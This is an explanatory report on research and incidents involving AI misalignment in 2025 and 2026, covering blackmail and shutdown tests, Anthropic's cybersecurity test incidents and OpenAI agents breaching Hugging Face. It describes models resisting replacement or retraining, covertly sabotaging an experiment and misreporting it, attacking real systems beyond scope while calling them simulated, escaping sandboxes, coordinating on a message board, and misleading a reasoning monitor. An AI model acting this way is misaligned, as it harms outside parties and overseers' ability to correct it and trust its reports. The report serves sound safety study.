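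Conflicting instructions explain less of the blackmail than of the behaviour in the shutdown experiments. Most models still resorted to blackmail when Anthropic gave them no explicit goal and said that the replacement had the same priorities, according to a passage from its study that a reader quoted in reply to Rajamanoharan and Nanda. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, and some distrusted the executive or made up rules that permitted blackmail. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the setup. The result is better evidence than the shutdown tests that something in the models themselves contributed to the behaviour, but it doesn't identify what.

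### Anthropic's explanation from training text

Almost a year later, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) offered an explanation. Anthropic had considered three possibilities: its training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other skills had generalised badly, or its safety training had left a gap. It now believes the gap was largely responsible. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of its safety training consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of a model using tools on its own. On this account, the model fell back in an unfamiliar situation on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes plenty of science fiction about badly behaved AI, and continued the prompt as if it were the opening of a dramatic story.

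Two findings support this account. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although the rate was still quite high under its own name. When Anthropic trained models on documents about its principles for Claude and on stories of AI characters behaving well, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

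The name experiment is better evidence than the story experiment because only the name changed. Better stories might reduce blackmail even if bad stories had not caused it. Anthropic also argues against the other two explanations by pointing out that further reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, improved behaviour. But that training used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the experiment hardly tests whether training for skills such as coding had contributed to the misbehaviour.

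The same work shows how a good test score can mislead, since training on examples that resemble the test can reduce misbehaviour there without a comparable improvement elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant declined temptations much like those in the tests, and its average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users about their own dilemmas, reduced the rate just as much, and the model trained on them did better on a broader assessment than the one trained on test-like examples.

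The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero on Anthropic's test. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, so their zeros are weak evidence. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than its successors in situations unlike its training. Anthropic did not train later models on those scenarios, so their zeros are stronger evidence. But the test is well known, and these results could partly reflect descriptions of it that may be in the newer models' training data.

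### What newer models did in summer 2026

Anthropic and its collaborators also searched for new failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) invented scenarios, ran them on models from six developers, and read the transcripts for harmful behaviour. In one scenario, an AI company's research agent has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's internal representations of introspection, but its managers have overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported a successful run. It admitted this only when the fictional project lead asked precise questions about what the run had used.

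Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them covertly. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Several of those ten often interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6, which did so in 13 of 20 runs. In another scenario, a company founder asked the agent to help hide a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered the company's records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

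With 20 runs, a measured rate of 55% is compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 74%, and a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate as high as 16%. Lynch and colleagues also warn that they searched deliberately for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so a model with a low rate may have misbehaved more often in a different version. They developed the sabotage scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 interfered in 8 of 20 runs, always openly, so the adjustments alone are unlikely to explain Gemini's secrecy.

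The paper's most convincing result comes from a simpler experiment, in which models read transcripts of another AI refusing an order on ethical grounds and labelled whether it had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that a "non-compliant" label would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases. The rate fell to 16.7% when it was told that the wrong label would discourage refusals, and was 27.8% when no consequence was stated. The transcripts were the same throughout, so the stated use of the label must have affected the answer.

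A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7%, mostly because the model gave no valid label instead, which Anthropic's rules allow. Some Claude models still gave wrong labels when they had an explicit option to abstain. Models from other developers made far fewer errors, but Lynch and colleagues had chosen cases about AI welfare and surveillance, on which Claude models tend to have strong views. The experiment shows a tendency in Claude models, but the other models may have similar tendencies on other subjects.

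### The comparison with ape-language research

In July 2025, after the first blackmail and shutdown results, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute published *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a broad critique of research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Anecdotes like this persuaded many scientists that apes were close to mastering language.

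The psychologist Herbert Terrace was enthusiastic about chimpanzee signing until he recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim, and that much of the signing looked like a string of requests that continued until food arrived. In his longest "sentence", which had 16 signs, Nim repeatedly asked for an orange.

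Summerfield and colleagues saw the same weaknesses in AI research, including reliance on anecdotes. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described how the model deceived a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, into solving a test meant to block bots. Retellings often left out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model.

Summerfield and colleagues also criticised some staged tests for lacking control conditions. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. Summerfield's group objected that this didn't rule out ordinary obedience. They also suspected that much of the alarm over such tests came from their cover stories. If a prompt tells a model to recommend one dessert but also says that another is better, the model may waver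 between them without frightening anyone. A model that wavers between finishing a task and shutting down may be doing something similar.

They also objected to describing models as "pretending" or "willing" to do harm. An actor can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone. Such language has persisted. In Fortune (2026), University of California researchers who had found models acting to protect one another from shutdown suggested "something resembling AI solidarity" as a possible cause. The article also gave a less dramatic explanation, that the models might be reproducing patterns from human writing.

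How much a missing control matters depends on the claim. If a developer says that its model never blackmails anyone, a single confirmed case refutes that claim, even without a control. Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can reveal worst cases, but they want evidence that the behaviour recurs. The blackmail results provide that evidence, with rates of 84% and 96%. However, the scenario was contrived, so the rates reveal little about what the models would do elsewhere.

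Developers release models in the role of an assistant with access to email and files, and a model that plays a blackmailer in that role does real damage, even if it is only playing a part as an actor would. Describing the character as having goals can help predict what it will do next, even if the underlying model has no stable aims. Anthropic's finding about names suggests that the character matters, so a result for one role may not hold for another.

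Summerfield and colleagues concede that their analogy fails in one respect. AI systems, unlike apes, improve quickly, so a study that waited for every control could be obsolete before publication. They still thought in 2025 that researchers had favoured speed too much. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) agrees that the staged scenarios are too unrealistic, but finds the behaviours concerning and recommends tracking real incidents alongside the tests.

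Some later work has better controls, such as Lynch and colleagues' labelling experiment and *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of tests designed to let researchers vary individual factors of a scenario and measure the effect of each. But in *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) find that many studies claim more than their evidence supports. They ask researchers to distinguish claims about what a model did from claims about its impact or internal causes, citing the shutdown dispute as an example of a missing control. When they rescored one set of model answers with different automated graders and cut-offs, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

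### When a model suspects a test

A model may suspect that it is being tested, because its training data includes a great deal about AI safety tests and many scenarios are not very realistic. It may then behave better than it otherwise would. eWeek's *Anthropic Says All AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail if Need Be* reports that in the 2025 blackmail study, the blackmail rate was 55.1% when the model thought the scenario was real and 6.5% when it thought it was a test.

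If those two rates stayed fixed, a model that suspected a test in half of its runs would have an overall blackmail rate of about 31%. A newer model that suspected a test in 90% of its runs would have a rate of about 11%. It would look much safer, even though it was just as likely to blackmail when it took the situation to be real. Developers who compare successive models on an old scenario therefore need to check how often each model suspects a test.

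However, the difference between the two rates doesn't prove that suspicion caused the restraint, because the model's beliefs weren't assigned at random. The runs in which the model called the scenario real may have differed in other ways, and a model already heading towards blackmail may have been less likely to question the story.

Suspicion can also raise the measured rate if the model treats misbehaviour as the point of the exercise. In 33% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures to comply in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's original shutdown test, its output raised the possibility that the notice was part of the real challenge. There were fewer failures when the model received an advance warning, but the share was 89%. One of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game may assume that the real puzzle is to take it anyway.

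In the 2026 sabotage scenario, it is unclear whether Gemini 3.1 Pro was more or less likely to misbehave when it suspected a test. It wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of 20 runs, more often than any other model. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference that could easily be chance. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so Lynch and colleagues do not treat the lack of a mention in the transcript as proof that the model took the scenario for real.

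Researchers can try to change whether a model believes a scenario is real and see whether its behaviour changes too. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), the experimenters used a version of Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, that they had trained to accept facts placed in a special part of the prompt. With no added fact, it blackmailed in 13 of 120 runs. When the special part stated that the company and its mailbox were real, it did so in 8 of 120. The count was 13 with the same statement in the system prompt and 20 with it in the user's message, so the statement had no clear effect. The model had shown little suspicion of a test beforehand, so we can't tell from this experiment how the statement would affect a model that often suspects one.

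A model can mistake a real system for a simulated one. In Anthropic's 2026 security exercises, models that were attacking real organisations wrote that they were in a simulation.

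## Why did Anthropic change its account of its 2026 test incidents?

Anthropic at first took such statements largely at face value. On 30 July 2026, a week after it began searching its test records, it called three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It withdrew that reading on 9 September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident and named two kinds of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when that could cause harm.

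Both accounts agree that the test machines had internet access that Anthropic had not intended. They differ on why the models attacked outside systems once they could reach them. People who say that an incident "was only a misconfiguration" usually explain how the model got access and assume that this also explains what it did next.

### The shared setup

Irregular, an outside partner, built all four exercises, each a capture-the-flag task with a fictional target. The prompts incorrectly stated that the model had no internet access, and did not specify which systems were in scope or limit where the model could look for the flag. In each run, one copy of the model worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours, without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released products.

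The exercises had other faults or oddities, which differed from case to case:

| Model | What was unusual about the exercise | What the model did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally made its own target unreachable, and the command for giving up did not work | Broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information | The run used up its budget |
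| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional company had nearly the same name as a real one | Broke into the real company's web application, copied user records and altered some | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A document mentioned a software package that did not exist on the public registry | Published a malicious package under that name, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
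| Internal research model | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped attacking it |

The Opus 4.6 case is the easiest to blame on the test setup. The model recognised that it could no longer solve the task and tried to abandon it, then tried to abandon it seven more times later in the run. Anthropic is less concerned about this case than about the other three, though it has examined it only briefly. The model never described its surroundings as a simulation. It treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages, and in about 1% it considered that they might belong to an unrelated third party.

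### The July account

In July, Anthropic argued that its models had concluded, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were simulated, because they had been told in the prompt that there was no internet. A capture-the-flag task also instructs the model to attack something. Designers of such exercises often add realistic details, so a realistic target did not clearly show that the model had left the simulation. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and it still held that view in September.

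Anthropic also took some comfort from the research model, the newest of the three, which stopped on its own when it recognised a real company. Anthropic thought this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three separate incidents were not a controlled comparison.

Some of the evidence against this reading was already in the July account. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the company's system was real and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. Anthropic also wrote that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed. So Anthropic revised its account in September partly because of new experiments and partly because it judged facts it had already published differently.

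The first correction in the press went in the other direction. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) carries an editor's note explaining that a misunderstanding with the testing partner had left the connection open and that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape". The note is still accurate after the September revision, because a model can misuse an open connection without having broken through any barrier to reach it.

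Anthropic changed its account in two steps. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, already attributed the incidents to "motivated reasoning" and recklessness as well as to poor operational security. It left open whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that their targets were real. By 9 September Anthropic had run its experiments, and it said it had earlier relied on the models' own statements because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

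The experiments are better grounds for accepting Anthropic's revised account than the company's willingness to blame its own model. A company that does so after first blaming the setup is more believable than one that moves the other way, but Anthropic also cites the incidents as a reason to slow frontier AI development, a policy it supports, so the revision isn't simply an admission against its own interest.

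### How Mythos 5 treated the evidence

When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the output of each command from the incident, one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly interpreted new evidence as a sign of a real system in only three places, about 1% of its actions. It described the output as part of the simulation 72% of the time and did not address whether the system was real in the remaining 27%.

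Part of this gap has an innocent explanation. The copies were asked a direct question, and they had not read the false statement in the prompt that there was no internet. Anyone who trusts such a statement should need more evidence before concluding that a website is real.

The assurance justifies a model's belief that it is in a simulation at the start of a run, but not hundreds of actions later, unless a good simulation would have produced almost the same evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assurance makes a model 99% sure that it is in a simulation, so the odds of being on the real internet are 1 to 99. Suppose also that each independent piece of evidence is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, each piece doubles the odds. After ten pieces, the odds are 1,024 to 99, or a probability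 of about 91% that the model is on the real internet.

As Mythos 5 encountered more of the real internet, its answers moved in the opposite direction to the one this calculation predicts. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model decided to publish the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility. The figure fell to about 15% by its 250th action and was close to zero when it published the package, at around action 1,400.

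The answers changed again after compaction, a routine step in long runs in which the harness replaces the older part of the record with a summary. After the second compaction, the share of answers acknowledging possible real effects jumped to about 40%. This suggests that the model's accumulated reasoning had kept it from changing its conclusion, although the share had fallen after the first compaction.

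The next experiment tested whether the model's stated belief affected its behaviour. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from just before it committed to its plan and added cues, such as certificate details, that made the internet look either more real or more obviously fake. With the realistic cues, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. In one replay, it wrote that the site was either real or a very complete simulation and that it was "proceeding regardless".

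In replays where Anthropic added a line to a command's output stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never continued with its original route to publishing the package. In 22% of these replays, it looked for a simulated registry to use instead. The model could evidently act on the fact that a target was real, but only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Recklessness explains these results without settling what the model believed. A model that thinks there is a 10% chance it is about to damage a stranger's computer should stop and check, but Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real. When it admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance at 5%, then called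 that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

The evidence that the model was hiding what it knew is weaker. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic found a signal meaning roughly "this is real" in 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 wrote that its environment was simulated. Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive and says it found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

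Anthropic suspects that much of the bias came from momentum, meaning that the model continued a course of action because it had already started it. Consistent with this, reminders of the task's limits wore off quickly. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 stopped fell from 90% to 55% after one further turn, compared with 0% without a reminder.

### The research model and Opus 4.7

The research model considered more seriously whether the internet it had reached was real. After losing its target, it tested its connection and wrote about the question at great length. It concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. A separate copy of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece, classed 66% of it as signs of the real internet, while the original had classed only 31% that way. Some of the evidence was confusing, such as replies that arrived implausibly fast.

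In replays of the same period of deliberation, the model repeated the mistake 75% of the time, deciding that it was in a simulation. It was much more open about the error than Mythos 5, and admitted at least some bias every time Anthropic asked.

Replays also undercut the hopeful conclusion that Anthropic had drawn in July from the model's decision to stop. In replays that started at the moment it had recognised a real company, the model broke off its attack only 5.5% of the time. With a fictitious name in place of the real one, it never broke off. Evidence that the company was real therefore made a difference, but the model's restraint in the actual incident may have been luck.

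The setup explains much more of the research model's behaviour than of Mythos 5's, because the research model always quit soon after losing its target when it was allowed to. Without that option, it had a strong drive to finish. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation and added only clear evidence that the internet was real, the model stopped pursuing the real targets but went looking for simulated ones every time. A model that searches that hard for something it is allowed to attack will probably mistake a real target for a simulated one eventually.

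Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It knew that it was dealing with a real company and assumed that the company was part of the exercise, since it could reach the site from the exercise network and the names matched. Anthropic restarted it from the point of discovery with various pieces of added evidence:

| What Anthropic added | Runs in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
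| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A notice on the site forbidding unauthorised access | 23% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The registration record contained nothing the model had not already accepted. The notice addressed the assumption it was acting on, and most of the activity that remained afterwards was reading pages, not altering data or bypassing a login. A prompt that stated the scope might well have prevented this incident. But the model questioned, unprompted, whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays, even though it had found hundreds of real people's accounts.

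### Rebuilding the exercise

Seven runs are too few to compare models, so the rebuilt capture-the-flag exercise is more useful for that. Anthropic ran eight models in it and also counted faking an identity and deceiving a person as severe harm. A second set of scenarios gave the model ordinary software work that it could finish only by probing or crossing its sandbox's boundary.

| Model | Severely harmful act in the capture-the-flag task | Attempt to leave the sandbox in software work |
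|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

With 150 runs, the sampling error on Mythos 5's 82% is about six percentage points either way. No other model came close in the capture-the-flag task, so Mythos 5's behaviour there was not typical of Claude models, but Mythos 5 did not stand out in the sandbox scenarios. Anthropic writes that it did worse than all the company's other production models across the replications, but the company's figures show that Sonnet 4.6 left the sandbox more often.

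The 82% is hard to interpret because Mythos 5 was right to call the rebuilt exercise a simulation. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 reasoned that the whole environment was simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but described the people it met as bots or actors. It never committed severe harm while stating that both the infrastructure and the people were real. The same kind of reasoning was wrong and poorly supported during the actual incident, but it was sometimes well founded in the replication because a language model had written the messages that supposedly came from people.

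Severe harm occurred only when a model called something fake, so a later model could score better just by doing this less often, even if it was still as likely to do harm when it did. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 called things fake less often and were also less likely to do harm when they did, which is some reassurance.

Models that suspected a test behaved better in the 2025 blackmail tests but worse in the 2026 incidents. A hacking exercise gives a model permission to attack targets that aren't real, so a model that thinks a target is fake has reason to consider attacking it allowed. In an ethical dilemma, a model that thinks the scenario is fake may instead infer that its conduct is being graded.

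The automated auditor was also provoking the models, so the figures do not estimate how often Mythos 5 would attack outsiders in a typical security test, let alone in ordinary work.

### How the model's reasoning misled a monitor

Anthropic also ran the transcripts through the monitors it uses elsewhere. Mythos 5's written reasoning misled one monitor, which reviews records after the event. That monitor flagged 1% of actions, which would probably have been too few for Anthropic to notice the incident.

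Hiding the reasoning from monitors would not be a general solution. The same monitor caught the research model's incident only because that model noticed the harm and wrote about it. The monitor flagged nothing in the commands and results themselves. Opus 4.7, which wrote openly that it was dealing with a real company, had about half of its actions flagged during the attack. A monitor that reads the chain of thought is therefore good at catching misconduct that a model describes accurately, but poor at catching it when the model has convinced itself of something false.

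Systems that block actions during a run did better, though unevenly. The classifier in Claude Code's "auto mode", which checks actions before an agent takes them, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suspects the research model's run looked too much like a normal exercise. The filters on Anthropic's public models would have stopped all three runs almost immediately, but testers switch them off because they would also stop any legitimate capture-the-flag test.

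### The search for a cause in training

If the incidents reflected a disposition in the models, it presumably came from their training, although Anthropic found no single root cause there. One possible cause was reinforcement learning. Many of its practice tasks take place on imitation websites, and some were broken, so the intended solution wasn't available. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 did something reckless or dishonest, such as paying for a ticket with a colleague's card, and justified it by saying the site was fake. Although the site was fake, a model that practises this may learn that uncertain surroundings are probably simulated and that anything is acceptable in a simulation.

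The numbers do not fit that explanation well. Such episodes became rarer during Mythos 5's training, which suggests that the rewards were not encouraging them. In the group of computer tasks where they were most common, the rate late in training was 0.14% for Mythos 5 and 0.21% for Opus 5, even though Opus 5 behaved better in the rebuilt exercise.

Anthropic's general measure of biased reasoning doesn't explain Mythos 5's record either. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while most older models scored between 4.5 and 6. Opus 4.6 was among the worst on that scale but did severe harm in only 21% of runs in the rebuilt exercise. Bias may be necessary for this kind of misconduct, but something else must have made Mythos 5 so much more likely to act on it. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking in flawed training tasks is the main reason some of its models leave a sandbox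 more readily than others, but says it has not confirmed this.

The best evidence about training is still the lower bias score of the copy that Anthropic trained on more tasks about appropriate limits. Some of these tasks are impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. When Anthropic left such tasks out of the released Mythos 5, its safety tests had shown only a small difference between the versions with and without them, within the normal variation between training runs. The tests had never included a security exercise with no permitted solution and conflicting signs of whether it was real, so they could hardly have revealed this failure.

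### The same model with the internet left on deliberately

In a separate case in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 and other models security exercises with internet access that it had enabled on purpose. UK AISI found 19 actions beyond the scope of testing in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in one sustained line of activity, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected, or 21%. Anthropic's higher figure of 82% came from an exercise built to provoke the behaviour, with different tasks and a different definition of misconduct.

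In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted a malicious change to a real person's software project and used fake accounts to press for its approval. The model referred to the people involved as "personas". To investigate the incident for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary from which the model resumed its work and simulated everything that followed (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real human with no connection to the exercise.

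After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 samples. That order was in a summary, where it contradicted other passages, and testers would normally put it in the prompt. Even so, confusion about the facts does not easily explain the difference between what the model said and what it did.

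These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one clear sentence always stopped the original route. The two groups used different transcripts, and Anthropic's sentence appeared in the latest output, directly before the model's next step, while AISI's additions were part of a long summary. This difference in placement might explain the conflict and would fit the fading effect of Anthropic's scope reminders, but neither group tested this explanation across both transcripts.

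Järviniemi and colleagues found the same gap in five other models, including two from OpenAI, but never observed Claude Opus 5.5 attacking. They suspect that Opus 5.5 improved partly because it recognises that someone may be testing its alignment. The size of the gap also depended on the question. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all made by Anthropic.

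They conclude that testers should treat misconduct in a simulation as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model wrote that nothing was real, because models have now called real systems simulated. This seems right for reckless acts such as attacking strangers' accounts. It is less convincing when the test is obviously a simulation, since a sensible person might also behave differently in an obvious game.

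AISI's researchers worked closely with Anthropic, so their agreement is useful but not fully independent. AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR. As of early December 2026, METR had not published a report from its own investigation of Anthropic's four incidents.

Two other METR reviews of Anthropic from the same autumn are easy to mistake for that investigation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report and called their review relatively lightweight. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but that assessment covered a different subject, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. If similar terms apply to the incident investigation,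 readers may be unable to check all the reasons for METR's conclusions.

### How much the setup explains

The open connection explains why real organisations were harmed, and it is the easiest thing to fix. Some commentators still treat it as the main lesson. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covered the September account and concluded that the problem was the supply chain for AI tests, not four separate model failures. The shared partner is a good reason to examine that supply chain, but a common fault in the setup can't explain why the models reacted to it so differently.

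Other faults in the setup partly explain what the models did. The false statement about the internet gave them reason to treat their first discoveries as simulated. Opus 4.7 had no stated scope to check that assumption against, and the Opus 4.6 version and the research model had impossible tasks and no working way to give up. A better exercise would probably have prevented most of the harm those three models caused, even with the internet connection open.

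As a result, Anthropic now requires outside testers to confirm that a task is solvable and to state what is in and out of scope. They should also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, which mislead the model if they are false. An instruction still applies even if the network is open.

Better instructions might not have been enough for Mythos 5. In July, Anthropic thought Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet at all if the prompt had clearly explained the scope. The rebuilt exercise did state a scope, but in most runs Mythos 5 still went beyond it and did something severely harmful. An auditor was provoking the model and the targets were simulated, so this result does not prove that a clearer prompt would have failed in the original run. But the original run lasted more than 1,800 actions, and a reminder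 of the scope had already lost much of its effect after three actions.

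## Was the Hugging Face breach a failure of the models or of the company?

The evidence against both OpenAI and its models is stronger in the Hugging Face breach than in most of Anthropic's incidents. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 often wrote that they were acting outside their task, and carried on, whereas Anthropic's models mostly wrote that their targets were simulated or part of the exercise. OpenAI had also discovered, days before the breach, that agents in the same kind of test had taken over one of its own servers.

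### Eight weeks of warnings

The tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each requires an agent to attack a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a flag to prove the attack worked. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access, but let them install software packages from a shared internal server. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents in training had begun leaving each other notes on that server in May. The first was a request for a missing file, and over time the notes became a message board.

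| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | Let the work continue |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The package server crashed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | Rebuilt the server, blocked the route the agents had used, and resumed the tests on 7 July |
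| 8 July | Agents got back onto the internet and started a new message board | Nothing until a new alert on 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which shut them out on 13 July | Nothing until a new alert on 19 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the breach | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19–21 July | The new alert led OpenAI to Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

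The agents reached the internet through a flaw in the package server and found Hugging Face login credentials that were already exposed online. They used these, along with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to take control of part of its infrastructure.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face announced the breach, it knew that an autonomous system of AI agents had attacked it but not which model was behind them. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, and KQED quotes its statement that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting. Its logs were good evidence of what the agents had done, but they could not show whether a criminal had sent them or a test had gone wrong. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July by comparing its findings with Hugging Face's. Hugging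 Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and had itself found the hostname of OpenAI's package server and an outside storage account that the agents had used.

### The case against the company

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues make this case most fully in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (3 November 2026). The article presents a report from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, which examines the breach as a matter of "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards, for which the law can hold a company accountable. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 64-day sequence of such failures, from the first sighting on 26 May to 29 July, when OpenAI found one last version of the research model still running. They see no evidence that these agents were impossible to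 control.

OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July is the hardest to defend. By then responders had found that agents had created their own user account on the package server and installed scripts that let them run commands there. OpenAI fixed the flaw it knew about and restarted testing within two days. Within about a day, the agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time, although responders had noticed it on 27 June. That may explain the decision, but it was another failure within the company.

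Not For Private Gain (2026) assesses whether OpenAI is keeping the promises it made when it restructured. It lists other choices that employees made: how to test a model of unknown capability, whether and how to supervise it, and what to do when they learned that models were coordinating to escape. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, similarly noted in a letter to Congress that OpenAI had set the objectives and controlled the safeguards.

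Some security specialists regard the breach as an ordinary failure of isolation. The Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* quotes Junade Ali, a fellow of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, who said OpenAI had given an offensive hacking agent indirect access to the internet, which allowed it to escape. Newstex's *From simulation to reality* reproduces a stronger criticism from Andrew Chipman of the security firm ProCircular, who saw no sign that OpenAI had taken "any basic measures" to isolate the model and said the test environment should have been physically separate from the public internet.

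Chipman's first point is too strong, because OpenAI had blocked direct access and the agents got through by finding flaws that neither OpenAI nor the server's maker knew about. But his remedy would have worked, because agents can't use a flaw in a package server to reach the outside if the server has no route there. OpenAI could have adopted much of this remedy on 6 July, as it did on 20 July, when it initially denied all outbound network access to its research sandboxes and cut them off from the package server.

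Better supervision might have prevented the breach even without better isolation. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, says that OpenAI relied on one assessment at the start of the test, although a long-running agent acquires new abilities and access as it works. OpenAI now says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate in hindsight, but it was already monitoring its internal coding agents this way and had not extended the practice to most of its research tests.

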